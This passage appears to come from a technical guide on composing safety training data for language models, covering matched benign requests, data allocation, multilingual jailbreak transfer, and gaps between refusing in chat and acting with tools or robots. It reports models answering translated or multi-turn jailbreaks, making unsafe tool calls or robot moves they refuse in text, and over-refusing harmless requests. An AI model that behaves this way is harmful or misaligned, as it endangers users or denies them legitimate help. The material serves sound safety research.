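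### Matched benign requests

Bianchi and colleagues suspected that their data contained too few harmless requests resembling harmful ones. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) tested that remedy on a much larger scale with WildJailbreak, a synthetic dataset of 262,000 requests and answers. It has four parts, which the health assistant can illustrate:

| | Harmful | Matched benign |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Asking for another patient's prescriptions | Asking for one's own prescriptions |
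| Adversarial | The same request disguised by a made-up story | A similar story around a harmless question |

To make the adversarial requests, the researchers collected tactics that real users had tried for disguising their requests. They found about 105,000 uses of these tactics in two datasets of conversations between users and chatbots, and grouped them into roughly 5,700 kinds. The requests from these conversations used about six tactics each. Samples of 500 requests from three earlier safety datasets, including Bianchi and colleagues' data, used about two tactics per request and covered between 66 and 84 kinds. The earlier datasets therefore left out many kinds of tactic, even though they covered many harmful subjects.

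The researchers then trained models on different parts of WildJailbreak, mixed with general instruction data. Training on either plain or adversarial examples improved safety on the other kind of request, but training on both gave the most robust protection. All four parts were needed to train a model that refused harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. Using more of the data gradually improved safety on both kinds of request, with no loss of general ability.

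Adding safety data may not increase over-refusal if the data include enough harmless requests. The Qwen team's experiments with WildJailbreak partly support this. Over-refusal rose as the data grew to 40,000 examples but was much lower at 120,000, so a developer who stopped at 40,000 would have concluded that more data increases over-refusal.

Adding benign requests can also make a model less safe. Lu and colleagues added 3,335 harmless requests that contained the same alarming words as their 1,000 harmful ones, with answers from another language model, and safety declined. When they strengthened the penalty on harmful answers to compensate, the model began to answer some requests in languages other than English. Lu and colleagues attribute the decline in safety to training on model-written text. The proportions may also have contributed, since the data now had more than three of these harmless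 requests for each harmful one. Developers should therefore measure the attack success rate again after adding benign data, even if they added it only to reduce over-refusal.

### Leaving out one category

An ablation can show whether a category of data is worth including. *HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing instruction-following data raised the rate of harmful answers from 0.05% to 4.88%.

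The result is easy to misread because the data didn't train the language model's own safety behavior. HyperSafe protects models that have lost some of their safety through fine-tuning on ordinary tasks. It attaches a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity and decides whether to refuse a request. A separate network, called a hypernetwork, produces a suitable classifier for each fine-tuned model. To train the hypernetwork, Aliev and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B separately on 18 ordinary datasets and trained a classifier for each resulting model. The ablation removed some of these models and their classifiers from the hypernetwork's training:

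| Category removed | Datasets removed | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.05% |
| Dialogue and chat | 2 | 0.05% |
| Math and code | 3 | 0.08% |
| Question answering and reading | 3 | 0.15% |
| Instruction following | 6 | 4.88% |

The instruction-following category was also the largest, with six datasets, while the others had two or three. In another test, Aliev and colleagues found that performance held up when they removed as many as four datasets but fell sharply beyond that. Some of the jump to 4.88% could therefore come from the number of datasets rather than their type. The experiment shows that a safety classifier may need examples from a wide range of *ordinary* tasks to work on new models, but it doesn't show what would happen if developers left one kind of harm out of a safety dataset.

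A fairer ablation would replace the missing category with the same number of examples from the others and test the model on every category. If the failure rate rises only in the missing category, the model needs that data. If it doesn't rise anywhere, transfer from the other categories is enough, and the developers can use that share of the dataset for something else.

Guan and colleagues trained models on cybercrime, physical harm or toxicity alone and tested them on the other two and on general safety. DPO transferred better overall than the three methods they compared it with, which adjust a model's internal activity instead of training it. It transferred best from a single domain to general safety. Related kinds of harm can therefore share some of their data, at least when the requests have a similar format.

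### Rules for dividing the budget

Developers can compare ways of dividing a budget by the harm they expect the finished model to cause:

**Expected harm = the sum over all slices of traffic share × severity × failure rate**

Traffic share is the proportion of requests that fall in the slice, severity is how bad one failure there would be, and the failure rate depends on how much training data the slice gets. Severity is a judgment, and the results can be sensitive to it. There are several common rules for dividing the data:

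- **By traffic.** Each slice gets data in proportion to how often it occurs. This suits frequent requests but leaves almost nothing for rare, dangerous ones.
- **Equally.** Every slice gets the same amount. This needs no estimates, but it depends on how the developers draw the slices. Splitting one slice in two doubles its data.
- **By severity.** Slices where failures would be worse get more. Developers can also multiply severity by traffic share. Either way, the rule ignores how well the model already does.
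- **By worst slice.** Most of the data or weight goes wherever the model is doing worst.
- **By marginal gain.** Each new batch goes wherever it would reduce expected harm the most. Developers have to estimate that from small training runs.

Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, applies the worst-slice rule during training. Loss measures how far the model's predictions are from the training answers. Group DRO minimizes the largest loss of any slice, rather than the average loss that ordinary training minimizes. At each step, it raises the weight of slices with high loss, lowers the weight of the others, and updates the model with the new weights. This protects small slices whose losses barely affect the average. But a slice can have a high loss because its answers are badly written or unusually varied, in which case group DRO will keep giving it weight with little benefit.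 The method also doesn't account for severity unless developers build that in.

Weighting has a more basic limit in large networks, which can often fit all their training examples almost perfectly. A weight multiplies an example's loss, so once that loss is close to zero, even a weight of ten makes almost no difference. Two models trained with different weights can then behave much the same on new inputs. Stopping training early, or using regularization (a penalty that discourages the network from fitting its data too closely), helps preserve the effect of the weights.

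Weighting existing examples more heavily also doesn't add variety. In the health assistant's gap table, the 240 requests from supposed relatives described only 12 situations. Giving them ten times the weight would push the model to memorize those 12, while ten new situations might teach it something it could apply to other requests. It is usually safer to treat an allocation as a plan for writing new examples and to use weights for small corrections.

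Comparing rules fairly takes care because random variation between training runs can be as large as the effect of the weights. The safety test in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) is a useful example. Researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 math problems to measure how much less often it would refuse harmful requests. They repeated the experiment five times, each time using the same fresh sample of the data for all five versions of the training. They tested the models on 420 harmful and 350 benign requests. A language model judged the answers, because searching for stock phrases misses many refusals by fine-tuned models.

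### A worked example

Suppose a developer can collect 3,000 safety examples to divide among three slices. All the figures here are invented. In each slice, the failure rate falls from a starting rate *r*₀ to *r*₀/(1 + *n*/500) after *n* examples, so 500 examples halve it and 1,000 cut it to a third.

| Slice | Traffic share | Severity | Starting failure rate | Starting harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
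| A: common, mild | 0.90 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.036 |
| B: less common, mild | 0.09 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.018 |
| C: rare, severe | 0.01 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.060 |

Without safety data, expected harm is 0.114, and more than half comes from the slice with 1% of the traffic. The rules give these results:

| Rule | A | B | C | Expected harm | Highest failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 2,700 | 270 | 30 | 0.074 | 28.3% |
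| Severity | 136 | 136 | 2,728 | 0.052 | 15.7% |
| Traffic × severity | 2,269 | 227 | 504 | 0.049 | 14.9% |
| Worst slice | 0 | 1,100 | 1,900 | 0.054 | 6.3% |
| Equal | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.038 | 10.0% |
| Marginal gain | 1,001 | 561 | 1,438 | 0.036 | 9.4% |

Division by traffic does worst because it puts 2,700 examples into slice A, where the model already does well. The last 1,700 of them lower A's failure rate only from 1.3% to 0.6%. Even if failures in C were no worse than in the other slices, equal division would still do slightly better, at 0.019 against 0.020. The worst-slice rule achieves its aim, since no slice has a failure rate above 6.3%, but it gives no examples to A, where failures are individually mild but very common.

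The marginal-gain rule finds the division with the lowest expected harm. If *w* is a slice's starting harm, one more example reduces harm by about *w*/(500(1 + *n*/500)²). At the best division, this reduction is the same for every slice, because otherwise moving an example from one slice to another would reduce total harm. So 1 + *n*/500 must be proportional to the square root of *w*. The square roots for slices A, B and C are 0.190, 0.134 and 0.245, and the three values of 1 + *n*/500 must add up to 3 + 3,000/500 = 9. A's share of the 9 is about 3.00, which gives it 1,001 examples. The same calculation gives B 561 and C 1,438.

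This optimum is only 0.002 better than equal division, which is less than a developer could reliably measure. If C's true failure rate is 10%, a test with 200 requests has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Multiplying that by C's share and severity gives an uncertainty of about 0.004 in expected harm. In this example, avoiding dividing the data according to traffic matters much more than finding the exact optimum.

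The figures so far are for examples that help only their own slice. If B and C are related, so that each example for C also does half as much good in B as one written for B, the best division becomes 1,078 examples for A, none for B and 1,922 for C. C's data then protects B, and expected harm falls to 0.030. Keeping the earlier optimum would give 0.033. Dividing by traffic would still give 0.074, because it gives C too few examples to help B.

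The choice of rule matters less when transfer is broader. If each example helps half as much in every other slice as in its own, dividing by traffic gives 0.024, dividing equally gives 0.023 and the optimal division gives 0.022. Careful allocation therefore matters most where transfer is weak, and developers can find out where that is only by training on one slice and testing on the others.

Transfer can also do harm. Suppose the refusals written for C make the model needlessly refuse another 5% of the requests in A, and each needless refusal has a severity of 0.2. This adds 0.90 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.009 to expected harm, several times what the optimum saved over equal division. Developers can account for this by treating matched benign requests as separate slices, in which the failure is a refusal, and giving them part of the 3,000 examples.

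## Which languages and cultures to include

Each time developers add a language, they have to cover every other category of input again in that language, so few can produce full safety data in every language their users write. How many languages they need depends on how well safety training in one language transfers to others. If training in English and a few other languages also protects people who write in the rest, developers can leave most languages out of the training data and only test the model in them.

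Safety data in English alone wasn't enough in 2023. Researchers found that models often answered requests they had refused in English when the same requests were translated into a low-resource language, meaning one with little text online. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) cites a study in which a model from that period gave unsafe answers to about 83% of harmful requests in Swahili. It also cites a 2026 replication in which newer commercial models resisted most single translated requests, but conversations of several turns in low-resource languages still drew harmful answers 42% to 71% of the time, depending on the model and language.

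### Current failure rates

*How I Aligned Your Model* gives detailed recent figures for open models. Researchers at ETH Zurich built MSafeTemp, a collection of harmful requests and matched benign ones, and tested eight models on it. The table shows results for 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public English test set, and for their translations. Over-refusal is averaged over 60 languages.

| Model | Attack success, English originals | Attack success, translations | Over-refusal |
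|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5% | 10.1% | 10.2% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0% | 1.9% | 25.1% |

Olmo-3.1-32B looks perfectly safe in English but answers 13.7% of the translations unsafely. Llama-3.3-70B fails most often in English, so it needs better English data before more languages. Qwen3.5-27B does well in every column, which shows that a model can be safe in many languages without refusing everything, but it refused 17.0% of benign requests on a second test set.

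The English figures come from only 200 requests, and Llama's rate of 13.0% has a 95% confidence interval from 8.5% to 18.0%. The translations also contain details that the originals lack. When the researchers added new details to the English requests too, Llama's rate was 8.0%, still higher than in translation.

Averages over languages hide large differences. The smaller Olmo-3-7B failed on 38.6% of requests in Korean and 35.0% in Slovak, but on 8.5% in French, 5.8% in Amharic and 4.1% in Welsh. The model is probably competent enough in Korean and Slovak to give a useful harmful answer, but not in Amharic or Welsh. Wei and colleagues saw something similar with GPT-3.5 Turbo and encoded requests. A low attack success rate in a language is reassuring only if the model also answers harmless requests competently in that language. Otherwise the rate may rise as the model gets better at the language.

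Low failure rates on plain requests don't extend to jailbreaks either. Apertus-v1.5-8B failed on 1.9% of the plain translated requests but on 24.6% of requests in jailbreak wrappers.

A language model judged all of these answers. Judges from another model family mostly confirmed the direction of the main differences but agreed only moderately about which individual answers were harmful. The comparisons are therefore more reliable than the exact rates.

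### How MSafeTemp turns one request into many

A well-aligned model will often refuse to translate a harmful request, which makes it hard to produce safety data in other languages automatically. The researchers got around this by taking out the harmful words first. Their pipeline has six steps:

1. A language model finds the few words that make an English request harmful and replaces each with a labeled slot, such as "illicit substance". A second model, the judge, checks that the resulting template makes sense by itself.
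2. The first model translates the text around the slots and writes two paraphrases. The judge checks the meaning, the language and the position of the slots, and the first model repairs only the phrases that the judge flags.
3. The model fills each of the three templates with five sets of harmful details, written directly in the target language. This gives up to 15 harmful requests per original in each language.
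4. It fills the same templates with harmless details to make matched benign requests. Some of these have a legitimate purpose, but a full answer would still give away something harmful. The researchers used them only for training, paired with careful partial answers, and measured over-refusal on requests that a model can safely answer in full.
5. For local fillings, the model draws on a "cultural card" for each language, which lists local groups, organizations, events, public figures and sensitive subjects. The judge accepts an entry only if it fits both the slot and the whole sentence, and the model may then reword the request around it.
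6. The judge checks the finished harmful requests for harmfulness, language, coherence and faithfulness to the original.

The pipeline turned 2,500 English requests into about 1.84 million harmful and benign requests in 44 languages for training and testing. The researchers put all versions of an original request in the same set, either training or test. The 1.84 million requests count as about 2,500 distinct situations by the standard of the gap table.

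The yield also differed greatly between steps. 99.5% of the templates passed, but the judge accepted only 52% of the candidate benign fillings and found a suitable local entry for only 28% of the templates. A developer who copies this method can expect the benign and local slices to be the smallest.

Fifteen volunteers with experience in AI safety or moderation checked samples from MSafeTemp in 11 languages. They rated the requests 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness and 4.46 for cultural fit. Greek and French scored lowest for naturalness, which suggests that a widely spoken language doesn't guarantee a natural translation, although only one person rated each. The volunteers agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "benign" ones, often because a softened or fictional request still seemed harmful to them. MSafeTemp's over-refusal rates may therefore be too high, since some of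 the refusals may have been reasonable.

### What local content adds to translation

A translated request usually keeps the people, places and institutions of the English original. In one German example, Olmo-3-7B refused five requests for a message calling on groups such as football fans to join in harassment. When the researchers filled the same template with a German far-right movement and a far-right insult for naturalized citizens, the model wrote the message, but it refused after training on MSafeTemp.

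Local details don't consistently make models fail more often. To isolate their effect, researchers kept the template wording fixed in 12 languages and changed only whether the details filled in were generic or local. Apertus-8B failed on 11.2% of requests with generic details and 13.1% with local ones, while Olmo-3.1-32B failed on 14.0% and 13.3%, respectively.

However, the two kinds of filling exposed different failures. Only 40% to 45% of the harmful behaviors that either kind drew out of a model appeared with both. About 45% of the rest appeared only with local fillings, so generic fillings alone would have missed about a quarter of all the behaviors.

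Part of that quarter is probably ordinary variation between fillings, since two sets of generic fillings would also have given somewhat different results. In the wider tests, between 60% and 100% of unsafe answers came from templates that produced them with only some fillings, and testing one filling per template would have missed about half of the vulnerable templates. Local content still covers cases that translation can't produce, but a developer who has used only one filling per template could find many new failures just by adding more generic fillings.

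### What training on MSafeTemp gained and cost

The researchers fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models on MSafeTemp requests with refusals and helpful answers, mixed with general instruction data, and then applied DPO. The table gives the rates before and after both stages, using the HarmBench versions for safety and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, for mathematics:

| Model | Attack success | Over-refusal | Mathematics |
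|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3% → 51.4% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 6.0% | 80.2% → 72.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0% → 76.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0% → 68.5% |

Both Apertus models became safer and refused fewer harmless requests. Olmo-3-7B had the largest drop in attack success rate, but it then refused about a fifth of the harmless requests. Its over-refusal rate had reached 28.4% after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO undid only part of the increase.

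A test only in English would have missed this problem. Olmo's over-refusal in English was 10.3% before training and 10.1% after it, while in Swahili it rose from 0.3% to 45.1%. Attack success in Swahili fell from 20.3% to 1.0%, so a developer who measured only harmful requests would have seen only an improvement. For the health assistant, the same change could mean turning away almost half of the Swahili-speaking patients whose harmless questions resemble harmful ones. Some of these refusals may be partial. In a check on Apertus and Llama, most of the over-refusal that appeared after supervised fine-tuning consisted of partial or hedged answers.

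All four models lost between 7 and 16 points in mathematics. The researchers suspect that poor general instruction data contributed to the losses, and one of their comparisons supports this. They also trained Apertus-v1.5's base model, which had scored 67.6% in mathematics. It scored 66.8% after supervised training on the safety data alone and 58.0% when the training included the general data. The original Apertus-8B lost about five points with or without the general data, so that data can't explain every loss. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed little for Apertus-8B but fell by 5 to 8 points for the other three models.

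An average can also hide that safety got worse in one language. The success rate of attacks on Olmo in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%, although Amharic was in the training data. Perhaps the training did more to teach the model to respond in Amharic than to refuse. At least one language in Olmo's average had fewer than 30 scored answers, so the increase could also be partly noise.

### How far safety transfers between languages

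The HarmBench versions include 16 languages that were absent from the training data. They show whether the models learned to refuse in general or only in the languages they had practiced. Attack success on translated requests changed as follows:

| Model | Languages in training | Languages absent from training |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% |
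| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% |

Results improved almost as much in the languages absent from the training data as in the others. Some have close relatives in the data, such as Bosnian, which is close to Croatian and Serbian. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Basque has no known relatives and Apertus-8B's rate in it fell from 13.7% to 1.7%. The same model improved much less in Hausa, from 11.1% to 6.9%, and in Zulu, from 12.4% to 9.7%.

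The ability to recognize harmless requests transferred less well. Apertus-8B's over-refusal fell on average, but it rose from 3.4% to 12.3% in Basque and from 3.5% to 12.0% in Irish, neither of which was in the training data. Developers who rely on transfer for refusals may still need harmless examples in languages they otherwise leave out.

Transfer can vary much more across languages when the training data include only a few. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali and tested it with the MultiJail requests in ten languages. Among the languages absent from training, ordinary supervised fine-tuning reduced attack success from 14% to 6% in Italian and from 13% to 6% in Korean, but attack success stayed near 95% in Swahili and rose from 20% to 36% in Javanese. The models and data differ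 from those in the MSafeTemp experiment, so the number of training languages may not be the only reason the results differ.

Qin and colleagues propose using the model's own safe behavior in English to train it in other languages, so that nobody has to write answers in any language. For a harmful request in Bengali, one copy of the model, the teacher, receives the request in both English and Bengali, with an instruction to reason in English and answer in Bengali. Another copy, the student, receives only the Bengali. Training moves the student's prediction for each next word toward the teacher's, while the teacher stays fixed.

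The method gives most weight to the words that decide whether an answer is safe. Each word's weight is the teacher model's certainty, on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplied by one minus the probability the student model gives the teacher's preferred word. If the teacher's certainty is 0.9 and the student gives that word a 10% chance, the weight is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the student gives it a 95% chance, the weight is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. The method then rescales the weights across the answer.

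Qin and colleagues report that this method made models safer across languages than the supervised and preference training they compared it with, and that it also improved safety in languages absent from the training data without harming general ability. But the method depends on the model behaving well in English, so it would be a poor remedy for Llama-3.3-70B, which fails most often in English. It also can't teach a model about a local insult that the model doesn't recognize in any language.

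RefusEU, another 2026 project, found that training a model to refuse in English alone transfers unevenly to other languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* tested RefusEU's model, which was built from Llama-3.1-8B. Its attack success rate averaged 0.0% on MultiJail's nine non-English languages, compared with 3.3% for the original Llama and 0.9% after training on MSafeTemp. The test includes no over-refusal rate for RefusEU's model, so the zero could come partly from refusing too much.

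*The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024) introduced Aya Red-teaming, a set of harmful requests that includes about 900 written by people in French. Its labels separate global harms from local ones. Requests written by people are a useful check on models trained with templates. On Aya's requests, training on MSafeTemp cut the attack success rate from 2.1% to 0.5% for Olmo-3-7B and from 0.7% to 0.1% for Apertus-8B. The gains therefore extend beyond MSafeTemp's own style, though the rates were already low.

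Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *IndicGuard*, studied transfer between languages in a classifier that labels requests and answers as safe or unsafe. They trained one model on English and ten Indian languages together, and a separate model for each language, to separate the benefit of other languages' data from the benefit of a language's own data. The clearest evidence of transfer is the classifier's performance on requests in six languages outside the training data. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed harms and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.75 in Konkani to 0.84 in Nepali, compared with an average of 0.88 for the 11 training languages.

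Culture-specific harms were the hardest to detect. For answers, scores in the training languages averaged 0.82 on these harms, 0.87 on generic harms and 0.94 on jailbreaks. In Konkani, the score on culture-specific harms was 0.70.

IndicGuard's results suggest that a classifier's ability to recognize harm transfers between languages, though least well for local harms. They don't show how an assistant would respond, because an assistant also has to write a good answer in the user's language. Bramhecha and colleagues produced the data with machine translation, so the scores may be lower on requests that people wrote in these languages themselves.

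### What dataset totals hide

Developers can save work by using existing datasets, many of which are advertised as covering a dozen or more languages. Onuoha and colleagues checked what such claims mean for a speaker of one language. They assessed 20 datasets that include Hausa, Swahili or French, counting each language in each dataset separately, which gave 25 entries.

For each entry, they filled in 31 fields, including who wrote the text, whether a native speaker reviewed it, how often annotators agreed, and whether anyone could download it. They checked the answers against the paper's own tables for that language, the dataset's description and the released files. One person assessed each entry, and the team reviewed doubtful cases together, so the judgments of severity are less certain than the counts.

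The totals turned out to be misleading in several ways:

- Some data didn't exist in the advertised amount. One benchmark's paper describes 986 Hausa items, but the release had 300. Another project advertised 17,150 annotated tweets, including Hausa ones, and never released them.
- Some datasets contained the same text. Four Swahili datasets draw on one pool of tweets, and one of them presents 101,014 items merged from three earlier collections. Adding up the totals would count many tweets several times.
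- Quality varied within a single dataset. UbuntuGuard put Hausa and Swahili through the same translation process, with a passing score of 70. Its Swahili policy documents scored 93.3 and its Hausa ones 66.4, but the release included both. Hausa conversations scored 93.3, so the problem lay in translating the policies rather than in Hausa generally.
- Few datasets showed that the labels were reliable. Only six of the 25 entries had a published figure for agreement between annotators in that language, and the lowest was 0.13 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

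The audit also shows which harms have data written in the language itself:

| Harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Native | Native | Native and translated |
| Harassment | Native | Native | Native and translated |
| Self-harm | None | Translated and adapted | Native and translated |
| Sexual content | Translated | Translated and adapted | Native and translated |
| Extremism | None | Some native | Translated |
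| Misinformation | Synthetic or translated | Native | Translated |

Neither Swahili nor Hausa has native data on self-harm or sexual content, and Hausa has no self-harm data at all, even translated. People often refer to both subjects indirectly, so a literal translation from English can miss the phrases that matter most. The amount of text online doesn't fully explain these gaps, since Swahili has native data on misinformation, from an election project, and French has none.

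Data for multi-turn conversations are also scarce. In both Hausa and Swahili, all of it came from UbuntuGuard, whose dialogues were written in English by language models and then machine-translated. Onuoha and colleagues connect this scarcity to the replication in which long conversations still jailbroke models that resisted single requests. The pattern is consistent with that connection, but the audit didn't compare models trained with and without such data, so it can't show that the missing data caused the failures. Commercial developers may also have private data that the audit couldn't include.

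### A procedure for choosing languages

The evidence favors testing many languages, training on a varied selection of them, and saving native authors for content where translation is likely to fail. A developer could proceed as follows:

1. List the languages that users are expected to write in. Add others that the model can answer competently, because an attacker can choose any of them.
2. Translate a few hundred harmful and matched benign requests into each language, with several fillings per template. Measure attack success and over-refusal separately, and have a native speaker check a sample.
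3. If the model fails in English too, improve the English data first. If it is safe in English and fails elsewhere, add translated examples or use the English behavior as a teacher.
4. Train on languages from different families and with different amounts of online text. Leave some out on purpose, including at least one that the model knows poorly, and test those as well.
5. Add data in the languages that didn't improve. For Apertus-8B, these would be Zulu and Hausa rather than Basque. Where attack success fell but over-refusal rose, add benign examples instead of more refusals.

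The source of the examples can differ between subjects within one language. The health assistant might divide the work like this:

| What changes between languages | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Only the wording | An unsafe dose of a common medicine | Translation, with a sample checked by a native speaker |
| Names and institutions | A request for another patient's records at a local clinic | Templates with local fillings, checked in the same way |
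| How people express the problem | An indirect mention of self-harm | Native authors |
| What a good answer contains | A patient whose partner withholds their medicine | Native authors who know the local services |
| How a conversation develops | Pressure that builds over many turns | Native authors for the tests and some of the training data |

If native authors are scarce, their time is best spent on the last three rows and on reviewing translated benign requests, the part of MSafeTemp whose labels the volunteers disputed most. If developers buy or download data instead, they should open the files for each language, count the distinct items and find out who wrote them.

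## Which formats to include, from conversation to tool use

Translating a request doesn't change the model's options, which are to answer or refuse. With tools, the model can also carry out the request itself. Training on written refusals may not teach it how to act when it has tools, and Anthropic blamed a gap of this kind for much of Claude 4's misconduct. Developers also have to decide which conversation lengths, input lengths and writing styles need their own examples.

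### Refusing in text and acting with tools

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested whether five open models that refuse a request in chat also refuse to carry it out when given tools. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful and half harmless. Each request has three versions: plain chat, chat with tools, and chat with tools plus the sort of pressure that jailbreaks use. The tools could, for example, retrieve a patient's record or change a student's grade. Fixed rules flagged a tool call as unsafe for reasons such as requesting protected data or skipping a required approval.

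The main measure of the gap between chat and tool use is the share of harmful requests refused in chat for which the model makes an unsafe call once it has tools. Suppose the health assistant refuses 150 of 200 harmful requests in chat, and makes unsafe calls for 45 of those 150 when it can use the records tool. The gap is then 45/150, or 30%.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Gap with tools | Gap with tools and pressure |
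|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |

Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-70B refused about equally often in chat, but the gap between chat and tool use was more than twice as large for Qwen, which a chat test alone would have missed. Pressure widened the gap in only two of the models, and it added less than the tools alone had.

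Command R's small gap offers limited reassurance, because the model called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools for 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found a similar pattern in six frontier models. The share of interactions without a forbidden call ranged from 21% to 80%, but from 11% to 24% among interactions with at least one tool call. The second measure somewhat understates the safety of cautious models, since making no call is often the right response to a harmful request. Measuring tool use on harmless requests helps distinguish caution from a general tendency not to use tools.

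To look for a cause inside the models, Gupta and colleagues also measured a signal in each model's internal activity that separates harmful from harmless requests. Earlier work had linked this signal to refusal. The signal was weaker with tools than in chat in four of the five models, and a weaker signal predicted unsafe calls in all five. The researchers then restored the signal to its chat level while the model had tools. This prevented 13% to 34% of unsafe calls in four models and 90% in Gemma, which had made few to begin with.

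In most of the cases that improved, the model made no call. Of the calls the models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe. The signal therefore seems to influence whether a model acts much more than how safely it acts. If training on refusals works mainly by strengthening this signal, it will reduce unsafe calls largely by reducing all calls, and models will need other examples to learn to use a tool safely.

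The prompts with tools also mention those tools by name, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having tools from the effect of the new wording. It also scored tool calls without executing them, so it didn't measure harm that builds up over several steps.

### The same gap on a robot

In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) asked seven frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to perform five unsafe tasks with a two-armed robot. One task was to put a can of compressed air on a burner.

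| What the model had to do | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Give a user instructions in text | 73% |
| Describe its plan in text, as the robot's controller | 84% |
| Write code for a simulated robot | 25% |
| Move the simulated grippers, using camera images | 19% |
| Move the simulated grippers, using images and a list of the objects | 18% |

Six of the models refused 18% of 612 trials on a physical robot when they controlled the grippers' positions. Three of them also controlled the joints directly, and they refused 41% of those 252 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every text request but none of its trials on the physical robot.

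These totals make the study look larger than it is. All the trials repeat the same five tasks, each with one wording. In simulation, each model tried each task five times with each method of controlling the robot, so a single refusal changes the result for that combination by 20 points. The overall drop is too large and too consistent to be chance, but the results for single models and tasks are rough.

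Some failures came from poor vision. In the physical trials, the most common problem was that the model misidentified an object and never noticed the hazard. But poor vision can't explain the whole gap, because the list of objects didn't increase refusals in simulation. In text, models refused 172 of 210 requests involving the burner, a toaster or a battery pack in water. When they had the same information and also controlled the robot, they refused none. In the 174 physical trials where a model went along with the burner task, it never mentioned pressure, explosion or fire, although the same models raise these dangers in text.

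Training examples for such a system would have to show the model working out what could go wrong before it moves, which a bare refusal can't do. They should also include dangers that appear partway through a task. Only 12 of the 214 safety refusals on the physical robot came after the model had started.

### When training on text is enough

Safety training in text sometimes carries over to tool use. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) gave seven open models a tool that fetches a web page and asked them to use a page for a harmful purpose. In a third of the cases where a model called the tool, it also wrote a refusal in the same turn.

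The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 80 harmful requests with short written refusals and 80 ordinary requests with helpful answers. The data contained no tools at all. In three models, harmful calls became much rarer while harmless ones hardly changed:

| Model | Change in harmful calls | Result on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | −61.5 points | Still used the tool for at least 95% |
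| Hermes-3 8B | −54.8 points | Still used the tool for at least 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −19.6 points | Still used the tool for at least 95% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Fell | Tool use dropped to 81% |
| Granite-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B | Inconclusive | Stopped using the tool |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Inconclusive | Repeated fragments of tool calls |

The three successes show that a model can learn from text alone to withhold harmful calls and keep making harmless ones. The other four runs don't show that transfer is impossible, because the training damaged the models' use of tools in general. Nawal and colleagues used one recipe and one random seed per model, so a repeat might succeed in a different set of models. The tool only reads pages, so the results don't show that the same 160 examples would make a model careful with payments or patient records.

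A separate test in the same paper helps with choosing benign requests to match harmful ones. The researchers replaced parts of 147 harmful requests with neutral wording. Neutralizing the requested action raised the rate of tool calls by 19 points, while neutralizing the topic raised it by only 8. The models thus seem to respond more to the requested action than to the topic, although the changes also made some requests less specific or less natural. A good benign match would keep the harmful request's topic, tool and source, and change only the requested action.

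Withholding a tool call doesn't guarantee safety either. Before the fine-tuning, Mistral-7B made no call for 273 harmful requests but answered 64.5% of them harmfully from memory. Safety tests that include tools need to score the model's text as well as its calls.

### What training on agent tasks achieves

Training on examples with real tool calls can make a model safer but much worse at using tools. Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on AgentAlign, a public set of 18,749 examples that combines refusals of harmful agent tasks with harmless tool use. The model became much safer on three benchmarks, but it largely stopped calling tools. As a result, its accuracy on a test of multi-step tool use fell from 64% to 17%, even though the training data had the right format and included harmless examples.

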